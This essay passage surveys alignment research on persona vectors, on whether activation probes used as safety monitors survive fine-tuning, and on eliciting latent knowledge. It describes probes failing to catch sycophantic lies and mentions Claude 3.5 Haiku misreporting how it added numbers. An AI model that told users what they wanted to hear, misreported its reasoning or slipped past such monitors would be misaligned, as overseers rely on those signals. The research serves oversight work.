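In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues followed four character traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model whose developers published intermediate versions. For each trait, such as evil or sycophancy, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of writing gave a direction for the trait. Adding that direction to the model's activations should make it show more of the trait.

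Researchers could extract working directions within the first 0.22% of the model's initial training on text. These early directions still worked on the finished chat model, even though they were quite different from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of more than 70 degrees). The direction for evil reached its full effect early, but the one for humour was barely effective by the end of the initial training.

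A concept can keep changing after a model has a working direction for it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features that first responded to single words and later to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the models' accuracy had levelled off. According to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), a feature's direction can also keep drifting after its meaning has formed, and settles only late in training.

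### Whether probes survive an update

Developers often update a model after building probes for it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and tested them, unchanged, on updated versions of those models. Some updates only compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Others fine-tuned it, for example to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

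Compression did little harm to the probes. Only 1.9% lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none became unusable, which Duan had defined as an AUROC below 0.70. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost that much, depending on the method, and 13.75% were unusable. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. The most robust probes distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound alike, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

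The information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe would work on them. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case only had to regain half of the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired.

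The repair is a practical analogue of de Blanc's φ, since it translates the new model's states into the old model's and then applies the old standard. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar result in models that were still training. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, but a simple map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases tested. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the concepts had not just rotated together.

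Some probes still work on a model's successors without repair. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which are trained only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

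Geometry explains part of this. If a direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe fixed on the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or about 87% for 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88 to 98%, somewhat more than expected from the angles. Some of the turning was probably in directions the probes don't detect.

Tsatsos's main test used the same collection of prompts as Duan's most robust probes, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. But the choice of prompts can't fully explain the difference, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also tested probes on this collection and found that they clearly deteriorated after training on refusals. How far a probe carries over seems to depend on the concept, the model and the kind of training.

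A probe's false alarms can also increase while its AUROC stays stable, because AUROC measures only whether the probe ranks requests in the right order. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. The same probes, with the same threshold, flagged 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

Directions used to change a model's behaviour also partly carry over to related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred directions that improve mathematical reasoning between such models, and in most cases the directions kept some of their benefit, 28% in one case and 74% in another.

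### Changes that a map can't undo

A map between old and new activations helps if the concept is the same and only its location has changed, but sometimes training changes how concepts relate to one another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. Training had made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

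A probe trained on every kind of falsehood still did well, so the chat models hadn't lost the information. But a lie detector trained on ordinary facts would have been less useful after the update, in just the cases where the model told users what they wanted to hear.

Training can also add concepts. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by learning one dictionary of features for both. Using a standard method, they found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of these were already present in the base model in some form. With a better method, they found features that were specific to the chat model, including ones for false information and for several reasons to refuse a request. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)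 similarly reports that activations as a whole stay closely aligned after fine-tuning, while some individual features are disrupted.

These results are fairly good news for anyone who has to maintain a translation, since checking and repairing a probe takes much less work than finding the concept again. But the researchers confirmed each repair with labelled examples, so they would have missed a change limited to cases that nobody can label. The updates were also small compared with the difference between today's models and much more capable ones, which may have concepts that people lack.

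The AI-written proofs of 2026 offer a little evidence on whether people can understand what an AI system discovers. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. So a system can find something people had missed for years and still explain it in their terms. But a proof has to be in terms others can check, and it needn't show how anyone found it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by the method children learn at school when it had used a different one.

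### When a new case needs a decision

People can know everything relevant about a new case and still not know whether an old concept covers it. Examples include whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for a diamond maximiser and how much to care about chimpanzees. In Arbital's example, we know the size of a chimpanzee's frontal cortex, that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, and that they have no language like ours, but these facts don't determine whether we should care about them as we care about people. Redefining "person" as a list of mental abilities answers that question, perhaps without our noticing.

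Arbital suggests that a formal method might map "carbon" to at least the ordinary isotope, recognise carbon-14 as a borderline case, and leave that case to the programmers. This would help, though the method would need some way to recognise borderline cases.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who studies how to extend concepts to new situations, says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several, and that some cases are mixed. He sees a change of ontology as one end of a continuum, with small changes of scene at the other. If so, decisions like the one about chimpanzees will arise even without new physics.

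### What a finite set of labels can settle

The researchers who argued that people revise their concepts according to their values also considered how to elicit latent knowledge. They imagined a program that uses human labels for easy cases to find a reporter automatically. They required that the reporter never answer yes when the truth is no, though it could answer no when the truth is yes. It also had to answer yes in at least one case that people couldn't label.

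If such a program existed, every yes it gave would be certain to be right, so people could add each case that got a yes to the labelled set and run the program again, perhaps with a new predictor trained on other sensors. If this process never got stuck, it would end with correct answers to every case, including those in which people would have to revise their concepts. But the original labels covered only plain matters of fact, such as whether a diamond was in a vault, so the researchers asked where the information about human values could have come from. They suspected that no such program could exist, but had no proof.

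A program could avoid the problem by knowing when to stop, but one reply is that this also requires knowledge of people's values. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. If the robot did the same to a diamond, the owner wouldn't care. A program might have learned from ordinary cases that moving and rotating things is harmless. To know when to stop, it would also have to know that mirror-imaging is harmless for diamonds but fatal for dogs.

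Several readers objected that repetition can't create information, because whatever the program concludes after a thousand rounds must already follow from the first set of labels and its other assumptions. Errors would also build up under a more realistic guarantee. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of 100 rounds without a mistake would be about 37%. The researchers agreed that repetition seemed absurd, which was the point of their argument, but thought it unclear how much the first labels already imply.

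Another objection was that the argument depends on always finding a predictor that helps with the next case. If at some point there isn't one, the process stops early and no paradox follows.

The most useful reply was that a reporter doesn't need an answer for everything. It could report that a case is ambiguous, and a planner could choose futures in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The reporter would still answer questions about undetectable thefts, because their meaning is clear even though people can't label them. Christiano and colleagues had set ambiguous cases aside anyway.

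This reply works for the narrow problem, but the dog example shows that it is hard to tell which questions are plain. "Is the dog healthy?" sounds like a plain question, and an owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to doubt a yes. An honest answer to "Can the dog digest its food?" would have revealed the trouble, so a reporter that answers plain questions honestly is still valuable if someone thinks to ask the right ones.

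Even if the researchers' suspicion is correct, people could still study a network piece by piece and decide new cases as they arise. But they couldn't label a fixed set of easy cases once and have a program safely extend their concepts to everything else.
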